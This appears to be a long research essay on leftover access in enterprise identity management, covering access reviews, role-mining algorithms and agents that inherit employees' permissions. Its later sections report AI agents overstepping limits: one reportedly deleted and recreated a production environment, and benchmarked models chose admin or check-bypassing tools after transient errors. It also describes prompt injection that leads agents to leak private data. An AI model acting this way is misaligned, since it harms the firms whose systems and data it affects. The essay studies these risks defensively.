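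Forcing reviewers to explain their decisions may not help much. One expert's company required a note for each entitlement, but a reviewer got past the check by entering question marks every time. The Norwegian hospital staff had done much the same when the record system required a reason.

Some commercial software already recommends answers to reviewers. Microsoft's review tool can recommend denying access to anyone who hasn't signed in during the past 30 days, and it shows reviewers the date of the last sign-in. When the review covers access to a single application, it bases the recommendation on the person's last activity in that application. This could flag Ruth's access to a purchasing application she no longer opens, but not her old right to approve payments in the finance system, because she uses that system every day to read the ledger. The tool would also recommend removing her from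 an application she needs only once a year.

Baumer and colleagues' data give some idea of how much excess better recommendations could remove. For every entitlement, the preselected answer was right in one of the two groups and wrong in the other. The researchers simulated a review with perfect advice by combining only the decisions where the preselected answer was right. Even then, the excessive share only fell to 17.8%, compared with 23.8% when the advice was always wrong. But these students had no reason to trust the preselected answers, because each group saw the same one for every entitlement. Reviewers would probably follow a system with a good record more often, including when it was wrong.

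Large language models could use job descriptions and project records as well as sign-in dates. In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, Kern suggested using such models to find errors in access data or give reviewers a clearer overview, but knew of no research that had tried either. The closest recent evidence is about personal privacy. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found that language models' decisions agreed with those of most users up to 86% of the time.

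Agreement with human reviewers would be a misleading test of an AI reviewer in a workplace. A program that approved everything would have matched 98.7% of reviewers' decisions in the telecommunications company's campaign. An AI system that learned from those decisions could also score well while removing nothing. A fair test needs cases with independently established answers, like the 160 entitlements in the student experiment. It should also measure what managers do with the advice, because a better explanation of a permission doesn't change who gets blamed when a revocation stops someone from working.

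### Cleaning up without a campaign

Some problems in access records don't require a manager's judgement. Kern and colleagues tested this at the financial company whose redundant grants they had counted, using automatic checks that searched for particular faults and proposed a correction for each. In their design, a company runs the checks continuously rather than waiting for the next campaign. Software can correct simple faults automatically, while the people responsible for the access decide on the rest.

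The researchers first deleted the 590 empty business roles and revoked about 24,600 direct grants to people who already had the same access through a role. In a second round, they looked for access that every member of a business role had, added it to the role, and revoked the roughly 72,000 direct grants this made unnecessary. They couldn't consult the people responsible for the roles, so they simulated their answers by assuming that 80% of the proposals would be accepted.

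The clean-up reduced redundant access by 22.4% and the complexity of the records by 9.6%, but it didn't reduce anyone's authority. The total number of grants, counting every route, fell by 254,084, and the number of redundant grants fell by the same amount.

The work could still help remove excess access later. Revoking access is more likely to work when there are fewer duplicate routes to it, and a simpler set of roles gives reviewers less to understand. The company had also wanted to identify excessive access, but the researchers had no access logs and couldn't question the staff who understood the work. Kern's analysis of job changes at another company came closer to doing so.

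The second round of the clean-up could also make existing excess harder to remove. If every planner has kept the right to export the supplier list, an automatic check would propose adding it to the planning role. If the person responsible for the role agreed, the right would look like a normal part of the job at the next review, and every new planner would get it on their first day.

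## How does role mining work, and where does it break down?

*Role mining* uses software to work out a whole set of roles from the access people already hold. Organisations use it because designing roles from the top down, where analysts study each job and write a role to match, is slow. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) cites earlier work that identified finding roles as the most expensive step in adopting role-based access. Mining from the bottom up saves much of the labour, but the access people hold includes access they should have lost, and nothing in the records marks it.

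### One table becomes two

Role mining starts from a table, X, with a row for each person, a column for each entitlement, and a 1 wherever the person holds the entitlement. The algorithm looks for two other tables. Z records who has which role, and U records which entitlements each role contains. Together they rebuild X by this rule:

x(i, j) = 1 if, for at least one role k, z(i, k) = 1 and u(k, j) = 1

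In words, a person holds an entitlement if at least one of their roles includes it.

Many pairs of tables satisfy this rule. A firm could simply give each person a private role containing everything they hold, which would achieve nothing. So role mining also needs a criterion for choosing between solutions. Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, in *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, describe three:

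- The *basic role mining problem* is to rebuild X exactly with as few roles as possible.
- The *δ-approximate* version also asks for as few roles as possible, but lets the rebuilt table differ from X by up to a chosen amount, δ.
- The *minimal-noise* version fixes the number of roles and asks for as few wrong cells as possible.

Few roles don't always make a system easy to run, because each role may need a great many links to people and entitlements. Molloy, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Role Mining Algorithms*, therefore score solutions by *weighted structural complexity*:

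cost = w₁ × roles + w₂ × person–role links + w₃ × role–entitlement links + w₄ × role–role links + w₅ × direct grants

A role–role link means one role includes another. The organisation chooses the weights. The score reduces to the basic problem if w₁ is 1, the weight on direct grants is infinite, and all other weights are 0.

None of these criteria mentions whether anyone needs the access.

### Six people and four entitlements

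Consider an invented finance department. Accountants 3 and 4 used to work in purchasing, and their right to create suppliers is leftover access.

| | Read ledger | Post entries | Create suppliers | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accountants 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Buyers 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An exact solution needs at least three roles, because accountant 1's right to read the ledger, accountant 3's right to create suppliers and buyer 1's right to approve payments must each come from a different role. A role that supplied any two of these would also give one of those people a right they don't hold. Three roles are enough: one for the ledger and entries, one for suppliers and payments, and one with only the right to create suppliers.

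That last role exists because two people changed jobs and kept a right, and it doesn't correspond to any job. Once it is in the catalogue under a name like "supplier maintenance", a manager has little reason to question it. Another exact solution puts the ledger, entries and suppliers into one role for accountants 3 and 4. That could easily pass for a senior accountant's role, and the next accountant promoted would get it.

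Vaidya and colleagues give a similar example with four people and five entitlements, where four cells of the table are wrong. The exact solution reproduces all four errors and needs three roles, although the correct table needs only two. One of those three roles combines a legitimate entitlement with one that nobody should have, so anyone who later receives the role gets both.

An AI agent with the "senior accountant" role could also create suppliers, because the role was mined from the permissions of a group of employees, two of whom once worked in purchasing. An audit against the firm's role definitions would find nothing wrong.

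### Exact mining on real data

*Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems* (Ene, Horne and colleagues, 2008) treats the basic problem as a graph problem. A line connects each person to each entitlement they hold. A role is a group of people and a group of entitlements in which every person is connected to every entitlement (a *biclique*), and the task is to cover all the lines with as few bicliques as possible. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

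Real cases turned out to be easier. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a grant it can safely set aside. In the six-person example, every grant that could share a role with accountant 1's right to read the ledger could also share one with accountant 3's. The algorithm can therefore set aside accountant 3's grant, solve the rest, and then add that grant to whichever role covers accountant 1's. This step alone solved seven of the nine data sets that Ene and colleagues tried, and left only a small remainder in the other two. The largest data set took 29 minutes on an ordinary PC.

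| Data set | Users | Entitlements | Grants | Fewest roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas large | 3,485 | 10,127 | 185,294 | 398 |
| Americas small | 3,477 | 1,587 | 105,205 | 178 |
| APJ | 2,044 | 1,164 | 6,841 | 453 |
| EMEA | 35 | 3,046 | 7,220 | 34 |
| Healthcare | 46 | 46 | 1,486 | 14 |
| Domino | 79 | 231 | 730 | 20 |
| Customer | 10,021 | 277 | 45,427 | 276 |
| Firewall 1 | 365 | 709 | 31,951 | 64 |
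| Firewall 2 | 325 | 590 | 36,428 | 10 |

In the largest data set, one role with 20 entitlements covered 2,804 people. But about four-fifths of the 398 roles each belonged to a single person and contained every entitlement that person held. This is roughly what we would expect from exact mining for an employee like Ruth, whose combination of old jobs and projects nobody else shares. Ene and colleagues suggest that such one-person roles could help find mistaken grants. Though they fail as shared roles, they may therefore be more useful to a firm than the roles that succeed, provided that someone follows them up.

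Role mining could do little to simplify other data sets. The 35 users in EMEA needed 34 roles, and the 277 entitlements in Customer needed 276 roles.

Researchers have used these data sets many times since. The first four come from firewalls that give Hewlett-Packard's outside business partners limited access to its network. Healthcare is a list of permissions that licensed or certified providers may receive. The "users" in the two firewall sets are ranges of network addresses, not people. Only Domino, from an email and collaboration server, and Customer, from the IT department of a Hewlett-Packard client, look like ordinary staff access. None of the nine records anyone's earlier jobs, so researchers can use them to measure how compactly an algorithm describes access, but not how much leftover access ends up in the roles.

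Even the compactness results depend on whether the aim is to have few roles or few links. Molloy and colleagues compared algorithms on most of these data sets. On the Americas small data set, Ene and colleagues' fast method needed 206 roles when the aim was few roles, while the rival HierarchicalMiner needed 428. When the aim was few links, the fast method needed 16,235 links and HierarchicalMiner needed 6,779.

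### Allowing two errors

The obvious remedy for the six-person department is to let the roles differ slightly from the existing grants. If the algorithm is allowed to get 2 of the 14 grants wrong, it can drop the accountants' right to create suppliers and produce two roles, one for accountants and one for buyers.

However, there are four two-role solutions with exactly two wrong cells, assuming that people with identical access get identical roles.

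| First role | Second role | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger, entries | Suppliers, payments | Accountants 3 and 4 can no longer create suppliers |
| Ledger, entries, suppliers | Suppliers, payments | Accountants 1 and 2 can now create suppliers too |
| Ledger, entries | Suppliers, payments (also given to accountants 3 and 4) | Accountants 3 and 4 can now approve payments |
| Ledger, entries | Suppliers | The buyers can no longer approve payments |

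All four solutions score the same on the minimal-noise criterion, even though the first removes the leftover access, the second gives it to everyone in accounts, the third gives the former buyers all the access from their old job, and the fourth stops the current buyers from working.

The algorithm that Vaidya and colleagues tested for the δ-approximate version never adds access, which rules out the second and third solutions. It lists candidate roles by finding what pairs of people have in common, then repeatedly picks the candidate that accounts for the most grants not yet covered. Here it would first pick the ledger and entries, which cover eight grants. The next choice is a tie. "Suppliers and payments" covers the buyers' four grants, and "suppliers" alone covers one grant each for the buyers and the two former buyers, which is also four. Whichever candidate the program happens to list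 first decides whether the firm removes the leftover access or the buyers' authority to pay anyone. (Many firms would forbid the buyers' combination of rights as a breach of separation of duties, but Vaidya and colleagues leave such rules out for simplicity.)

A larger department would break the tie, but the table still wouldn't show why accountants 3 and 4 have their access. Suppose they never worked in purchasing, but are specialists who set up foreign suppliers, which nobody else in accounts can do. The table would be the same. Any algorithm that receives only the table must give the same answer in both cases, so one that correctly removes the former buyers' access would also wrongly remove the specialists'.

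*Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (Frank, Buhmann and Basin, 2012) argues more generally that an exception isn't necessarily an error, and that an algorithm can't tell an intended exception from an unintended one without more information. The paper recommends that the algorithm report unusual grants to an expert, ideally with the least likely first. This requires far fewer checks than reviewing every grant, but it leaves the decision with the kind of reviewer who revoked 1.2% of the access in the telecommunications company's campaign.

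Role mining can also leave the unusual grants outside the roles, as direct grants. With every weight in Molloy and colleagues' score set to 1, the solution that minimizes the score for the six people has one role, for the ledger and entries, plus six direct grants. Its score is 13, and creating the buyers' role as well would raise it to 14. The two leftover rights therefore become exceptions, but so do all four of the buyers' legitimate ones, because there are too few buyers to justify a role.

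The choice of algorithm also affects which access counts as an exception. Eight algorithms run on the Domino data with the same weights left anywhere from 18% to 97% of access as direct grants. A firm that reviewed only the exceptions could therefore be checking about a fifth of its access or nearly all of it.

### The majority decides

The specialists and the former buyers are both minorities in their department. Suppose N people do the same job and k of them hold an extra entitlement. If the role leaves it out, k cells are wrong. If the role includes it, N − k cells are wrong, because everyone else gains it. An algorithm that minimises wrong cells therefore includes the entitlement when more than half the group holds it and drops it when fewer than half do. (The two accountants out of four were exactly half, hence the tie.)

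This rule can grant too much authority or too little. If 30 of 50 planners kept the right to export the supplier list, it becomes part of the job and the other 20 get it. If only 2 of the 50 submit the annual budget, their right to do so looks like noise.

Some algorithms count added and missing access differently, and Frank and colleagues tested one of these. Suppose an added grant counts w times as much as a removed one. The role then includes the entitlement only if:

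k / N > w / (1 + w)

With w = 9, a right goes into the role only if at least 90% of the group holds it. That would keep the export right out of the planners' role, but it would also leave out a right that 40 of the 50 planners need for their work. Changing the weight changes which mistake is more common, but no weight can separate leftover access from needed access that is equally widespread.

No one also knows what tolerance to set, meaning how many errors to allow. In tests on synthetic data, Vaidya and colleagues' method worked best when the tolerance matched the amount of noise they had added. It did worse at higher tolerances because the algorithm started removing correct grants. They acknowledge a real firm may have little idea how much of its data is wrong. If the experts' average of 22.8% excess were right, a firm that set its tolerance at 5% would keep most of that excess, whatever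 the algorithm did.

### Leftover access isn't random

Most of the encouraging results on errors come from experiments with random errors. Vaidya and colleagues generated tables from invented roles, flipped cells at random, and checked how well each method recovered the originals. Methods that tolerated errors clearly beat exact mining. Frank and colleagues ran a similar test with 400 users and 50 permissions. With up to 75% of the cells randomised, their models wrongly left out at most 8% of access and wrongly added at most 7.5%.

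In *Mining Roles with Noisy Data*, Molloy, Li and colleagues (2010) separated finding noise from finding roles. They first approximated the table with a small number of broad patterns and treated the cells that didn't fit as suspected noise. Then they looked for roles. The results came close to the roles they would have found in clean data, and the method worked better than mining the noisy table directly. It also lets an administrator inspect the suspected noise before any roles exist. The thesis *Automatic migration to role based access control* uses the same two phases.

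Random errors are easy to spot because they don't resemble one another. Leftover access often does, since people who leave the same job tend to keep the same things. In the weighted score with all weights set to 1, a role that gives m entitlements to n people costs 1 + n + m, and granting them directly costs n × m. The role is cheaper when:

(n − 1) × (m − 1) > 2

By this measure, a single leftover entitlement never justifies its own role, however many people share it. But if Ruth and one colleague both left purchasing with the same four rights, a role scores 7 and direct grants score 8. Because the algorithm minimizes this score, two people with the same old job are enough for it to create a role from their leftover purchasing rights.

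This also affects what a firm can learn from the order in which roles appear. In the real data sets, Vaidya and colleagues found that about 40% of the roles covered 90% of the grants, except in EMEA. They suggest that administrators examine the remaining grants individually because these are more likely to be wrong, though they could not confirm this. That seems a sensible place to start, but in Americas large it would still mean examining about 18,500 grants, and administrators would probably find Ruth's one-off exceptions before any access that dozens of former buyers share.

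A fairer test would simulate careers in an invented firm with known job requirements. Researchers could move people between jobs, let them keep a fifth of their old access in bundles, and measure how much of that access each algorithm writes into roles. I expect the results to be considerably worse than with random errors, but the experiments above don't show how much worse.

### Roles that mean nothing, and roles that age

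Ene and colleagues report that the biggest practical obstacle to using a compact set of mined roles was that customers wouldn't deploy roles they couldn't understand. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the criterion used to choose the roles. An algorithm that compresses a table produces the bundles of permissions that compress it best, and these may not match any job. Molloy and colleagues concluded in their 2009 comparison that firms are unlikely to adopt an entire mined role set, and that an administrator will more likely review the candidate roles and accept some of them.

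Roles that are hard to understand also make leftover access harder to remove. When Ruth leaves accounts, her manager can take away a role called "accounts". If her access instead comes from mined roles 17, 52 and 108, each of which mixes entitlements from several jobs, the manager can't tell which one belongs to Ruth's old job, so the safe choice is to let her keep all three.

One response is to give the algorithm people's job titles or departments too. *Mining roles with semantic meanings* (2008) proposes roles that an expression such as "works in accounts in Berlin" can explain. Frank and colleagues add a penalty when people with the same business attribute get different roles, and the firm chooses how much the penalty counts. This should help with someone like Ruth, whose purchasing rights would stand out among planners. It helps less when half the planners came from purchasing, because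 those rights are then common in the group. The penalty also favors giving specialists the same roles as everyone else with their job title, even when they need different ones. The evidence is thin because real data are hard to get. *Algorithms for Mining Meaningful Roles* used invented attributes and called this "regrettable but currently unavoidable".

Even good roles go out of date as the organisation changes. A firm can repair its roles gradually, or discard them and mine a new set at regular intervals. Kern, Baumer and colleagues, in *Optimization of Access Control Policies*, point out that the second approach assumes software can produce good enough roles without human help.

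Repeated mining can also spread a right to everyone in a role and then keep it there. Say that 3 of 8 accountants can create suppliers, and the firm leaves this right as a direct grant to those three because most accountants don't have it. Then two of the other accountants leave, and two people from purchasing replace them and keep the same right. Now 5 of 8 have it, so the next run adds it to the accountants' role and all 8 get it. The run after that finds that every accountant has the right and keeps it in the role, even if all the former buyers have since left the firm.

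### No answer key

Firms usually mine roles because they have no record of the correct ones, so researchers can rarely choose between algorithms by checking the mined roles against the correct ones. Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2010) noted that researchers didn't agree on a definition of the problem. They proposed treating it as prediction, where good roles should also describe the permissions of people the algorithm hasn't seen.

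Their 2012 paper tests this by setting aside 20% of users. The algorithm learns roles from the other 80%. Each test user then gets the roles of the most similar training user. The error is the share of cells in which predicted access differs from real access.

The best probabilistic model outperformed the other methods on some datasets. On Firewall 2, its error was 3.4%, compared with 19.5% for a method that builds roles by compression. It also performed best on a large enterprise's records of 4,900 users and 1,300 permissions. On Americas small, though, all five methods had errors of about 1%.

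These percentages are hard to interpret because most people lack most entitlements. In Customer, only 1.6% of the cells contain a 1, so a method that gave nobody any access would have an error of about 1.6%, lower than the best of the five real methods (1.9%). The percentages may still be useful for comparing the methods, which is what Frank and colleagues care about, but a low error alone doesn't mean that anyone could work with the roles.

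The test can also miss leftover access, because the people in the test group have job histories too. If 60% of them can create suppliers because they used to be buyers, a role that includes this right predicts their access better than one that leaves it out. The test filters out rights peculiar to one person, but it favors roles that include leftover rights many people share.

### Would mining usage logs fix it?

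It may be a mistake to mine the permissions people hold when the firm could mine the ones they use. *Role Mining and Policy Misconfigurations* (Molloy, Li and colleagues, 2010) lists logs among the incomplete data its methods could handle. The University of Illinois' *Experience-Based Access Management (EBAM)* project includes *Evolving Role Definitions Through Permission Invocation Patterns*, by Wen Zhang and colleagues, among its publications.

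If accountants 3 and 4 in the six-person department have stopped creating suppliers, the log has no record of them using that right, and exact mining of the log finds the two correct roles with no tolerance for errors. If they are specialists who do create suppliers, the log records that use. In the best case, then, mining the log has an advantage over mining the table of grants, where these two situations are identical.

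It works only when use reflects need, which it often doesn't. Role mining can soften one of the usual problems, though, because it pools the evidence from many people. Suppose each of ten planners performs a duty once a year, at an unpredictable time. A 90-day log has about a 25% chance of catching any one of them doing it, but a 94% chance of catching at least one of the ten. A role built from everything the group did would probably include the duty. (If they all do it in December, a log from April to June will miss it no matter how many planners there are.)

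However, pooling makes the role depend on what its members happen to do, including things the job doesn't require. If one person's use is enough to add an entitlement to the role, one former buyer who still looks up suppliers out of habit gives that access to all ten planners. The firm could require more people to use it, but in a typical 90 days only two or three of the ten will have performed the annual duty. If two of the planners are former buyers with the same habit, usage counts won't reliably distinguish the habit from the duty.

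Logs are probably more useful for checking roles than for creating them. If none of 50 planners has used one of the planning role's entitlements for a full year, that is fairly strong evidence that the role doesn't need it, much stronger than one person's inactivity. A manager who understands the job can then review a short list of these entitlements. This would catch the unused part of an over-broad role, including leftovers added by an earlier round of mining.

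### Mining roles for agents

None of the experiments above involved AI agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Some of the failures apply directly to any agent that runs under a mined role. Mining roles from agents' own access or activity raises further problems, because role mining depends on regularities that agents may lack.

Role mining's first assumption, according to Frank and colleagues, is that the data contain a role structure. Without one, any pattern the algorithm finds is meaningless. The assumption is reasonable for employees, since a firm hires several accountants to do roughly the same work for years. It may not hold for a general-purpose agent, which may prepare a budget report in the morning and reorganise a mailbox in the afternoon. There may be no other agent with a similar mix of work.

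It isn't clear what each row of the table should represent. Suppose Ruth's agent does 20 kinds of task, each of which needs 6 entitlements. Two of the 6 are common to every task, and the other 4 are specific to one kind. If the row is the agent, its mined role contains 2 + (20 × 4) = 82 entitlements, 76 of which are unnecessary for any given task. Mining usefully removes access that no task needs, but it makes the rest of the job-to-task gap permanent. If each row is a kind of task, the roles can be much narrower, but the firm has to sort requests into kinds before it can mine anything, and a new kind of request has no row.

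The contents of the cells are just as doubtful. If an agent with all of Ruth's access looks through the old acquisition folder for a template, the log records that it used her payroll access, and a role mined from the log would include that access. An agent with narrower access would have found a template elsewhere or managed without one. The log therefore partly reflects the access the agent was given, and mining it would turn the original excess into a requirement, much as exact mining does with the accountants' right to create suppliers.

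Usage counts are weaker evidence of need for agents than for people. If 45 of 50 planners use an entitlement, at least some of them probably decided independently that they needed it. But fifty sessions of an agent that runs the same model with the same instructions may all make the same unnecessary search, which is closer to one decision repeated fifty times. A majority rule would treat those sessions as overwhelming evidence that the agent needs the access. A new model could also behave differently once the firm installs it, and the old logs would then no longer reflect the agent's behavior.

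Agents may also distort the data on how people use their access. If an agent works through Ruth's session and searches every folder she can open, her leftover access would look active, possibly for the first time in years. A firm that mines roles from use should therefore exclude agents' actions, which it can do only if its logs distinguish them from people's.

Still, some agents suit role mining better than most employees do. An agent that processes thousands of invoices the same way does narrow, repetitive work, and its rare cases will show up sooner than a planner's annual duties. A firm can also test whether an agent needs each of its entitlements, which it could not do for every right Ruth holds. It removes one entitlement, reruns the same task in a test copy of its systems, and checks whether the result is still correct.

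Role mining for people lacks a record of which entitlements a job requires. For an agent, a firm could partly fill that gap by removing entitlements and rerunning the task. If the agent used 10 entitlements to produce a monthly report, the firm could remove each in turn, with several runs each because the agent may not take the same route every time. It would also have to test combinations. If the agent can read either the ledger or an exported copy, removing one at a time would make both look unnecessary, but removing both would leave it with nothing to report.

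## What changes when an agent holds access its owner rarely uses?

Ruth kept the right to create suppliers for years after she left purchasing, and nothing went wrong, mainly because she never thought about it. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess authority persists because its holders rarely use most of it. An agent working through Ruth's account has the same rights but not the same habits, so it may do harm with access that was harmless when only she had it.

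### How an agent could put dormant access to use

When employees forget they have leftover access, the firm is protected from some misuse of it. The Oslo nurse who didn't know about the right to open extra records could hardly misuse it. An agent doesn't need to remember its access, because its model receives a list of tools with each request. A tool for creating suppliers would be on that list even if Ruth last used it six years ago.

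The list of tools doesn't show everything the agent can access. It shows a database query tool but not the tables that tool can query, so the agent would find the payroll tables only if it looked. But an agent can look quickly, listing every folder an account can open in the time Ruth needs to find one.

If Ruth opened the old reporting database by mistake, she would probably notice the unfamiliar screen and close it. But an agent works fast enough that it could make hundreds of changes there before she read its summary.

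Outsiders can also steer an agent by planting text in something it reads. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The user's token covered those repositories, although the task didn't involve them. An outsider who wanted to use Ruth's dormant rights once had to steal her password or trick her into acting, but with an agent, a sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice might be enough. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a workplace assistant, since patched, that let attackers steal emails and other data.

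Attacks like the one on GitHub need three things at once: private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send information out. Leftover access can supply the private data. If Ruth's agent reads suppliers' emails and can send messages, her forgotten payroll access puts everyone's salary within an attacker's reach. Removing that access would protect the salaries but not the ledger, which is also private and which the agent needs for the monthly report.

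People approve most of the requests they see, which limits the obvious safeguard of asking the user to approve each step. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

### The case for blaming the access

The reply is that a delegated agent can do nothing its owner couldn't do. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines delegation as an account holder authorising a machine to use entitlements the account already has, and argues that this "does not expand the substantive bundle of platform rights". On this view, if Ruth's agent reads the payroll files, the real mistake was the firm's failure years earlier to end her access after the acquisition.

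This view has merit because Ruth, a thief with her password, or an ordinary script running under her account could also open the payroll files. Removing the access stops all of them, while restricting the agent stops only the agent. People also have motives that an agent normally lacks. An employee with leftover payroll access may look up a colleague's salary out of curiosity, and the accounts clerk that Sinclair and colleagues imagined could steal money and hide the theft.

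Reusing a person's permissions has practical advantages too. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends it over recreating an organisation's rules for agents, and gives the example of an assistant that inherits an employee's access to documents. A separate set of rules for agents would need its own maintenance and could go out of date, as the first set did.

I find this convincing about where the fault lies, but it leaves out how likely the harm is. Suppose 200 employees hold the same unneeded right, and each has an agent that can use it. If none of the employees uses it in a year but ten of the agents do, the agents have made harm more likely, even though they can't do anything the employees couldn't already do.

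Delegation also separates permission from intention. When Ruth approves a payment herself, she has also decided to make it. When her agent approves one, the finance system checks Ruth's permission but cannot check whether she asked for the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that users care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

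Even the definition in *Delegation Rights* limits the agent to actions that fall within both the user's privileges and the authorisation the user gave. Ruth can't have meant to authorise the use of rights she has forgotten, so the definition gives little support for letting an agent inherit all her rights.

Both sides would remove the leftover access. They disagree about how urgent this becomes when a firm connects agents to its employees' accounts. The urgency depends on whether agents use the leftover access more than their owners do.

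### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

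Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the interruption brief and said no customers had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), the outage affected one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

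The two accounts are mostly compatible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted the environment. The accounts conflict more sharply over a second incident, which employees linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first told the Financial Times that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

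In its reply, Amazon blamed a real outage on the access that came with an engineer's role. An engineer with that role could presumably have deleted the environment by hand. Amazon's main fix, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, would restrain an engineer with or without an agent.

The outage also fits the argument about dormant access. "Broader than expected" implies that somebody was wrong about what the role allowed, and that the error had gone unnoticed or at least uncorrected. An engineer might have chosen a smaller repair and never discovered how much the role permitted, though nobody has published evidence that this engineer would have. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check that, an outsider would need the rate of mistakes per change for people and for agents with similar roles, and Amazon has released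 neither.

No public information shows whether the role's breadth was related to the engineer's job history. The engineer may have kept the role from an earlier team or received it as an exception that nobody ended. In either case, the excess authority would be leftover access. Or somebody may have defined the role too broadly for everyone who held it. Amazon's phrase "a misconfigured role" fits this last explanation somewhat better, but it is too vague to rule out the others.

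### Do agents choose more authority than they need?

Experiments can measure how often agents use privileges they don't need, which a single outage can't show. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a test with 544 scenarios in areas such as business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones, such as the ability to bypass checks or use administrator rights. Any of the six can finish the job alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a powerful tool would be reasonable if the ordinary ones didn't work.

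The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service briefly unavailable", and the second call succeeds. The high-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and the researchers count its choice as over-privileged if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tried the advisers' enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through, bypassing the usual constraints.

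Six of the 11 models in the main test behaved this way in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models that anyone can download. It was 33.3% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Errors caused much of the over-privileged tool use. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, 5 came before an ordinary tool had failed, 13 after it had tried one ordinary tool, and 35 after it had tried two. So the headline result mainly reflects how agents respond to errors, which the test guarantees will occur.

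Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models. On a separate test of harmful tasks, one model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. This makes sense, since enrolling a student doesn't look harmful. Training aimed specifically at privilege did better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

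Suppose the ledger is briefly unavailable while Ruth's agent is preparing the report. The old reporting database has a copy of the figures, and Ruth still has administrator rights there, left over from the migration. She has forgotten the database, so she would probably wait for the ledger. An agent that switched to the database instead of retrying would be making the same choice as the models in the test. If the ledger were unavailable like this 100 times a year, an agent would use the old rights about 3 times at Claude's rate and about 33 times at Qwen3.5-397B's.

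Her payroll access is different because it doesn't help with the report. All the high-privilege tools in the experiment could complete the task, so the experiment didn't measure how often an agent would open files that couldn't help. Much leftover access is like her payroll access, because it belongs to other work.

### Would it help to show agents how powerful their tools are?

The agents in that test had to infer each tool's privileges from its description. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) added labels to the same 544 scenarios. Each label gives the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, but the agent can ignore it.

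The study tested eight models under five conditions. In the first four, agents saw only the labels, received only an instruction to follow least privilege and retry at the same level after a failure, had both, or had neither. The fifth condition labelled each tool with an irrelevant fact, its typical response time. Including extra tests on the three models small enough to run on a laptop, the study had 27,456 runs.

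The table shows how often agents used a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and how often they finished without using a high-privilege tool.

| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: labels | Too early: instruction | Too early: both | Finished without one: no help | Finished without one: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
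| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

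Labels reduced early use of high-privilege tools in every model except Claude, which had little room to improve. The response times didn't reduce it in any model, so the content of the labels matters.

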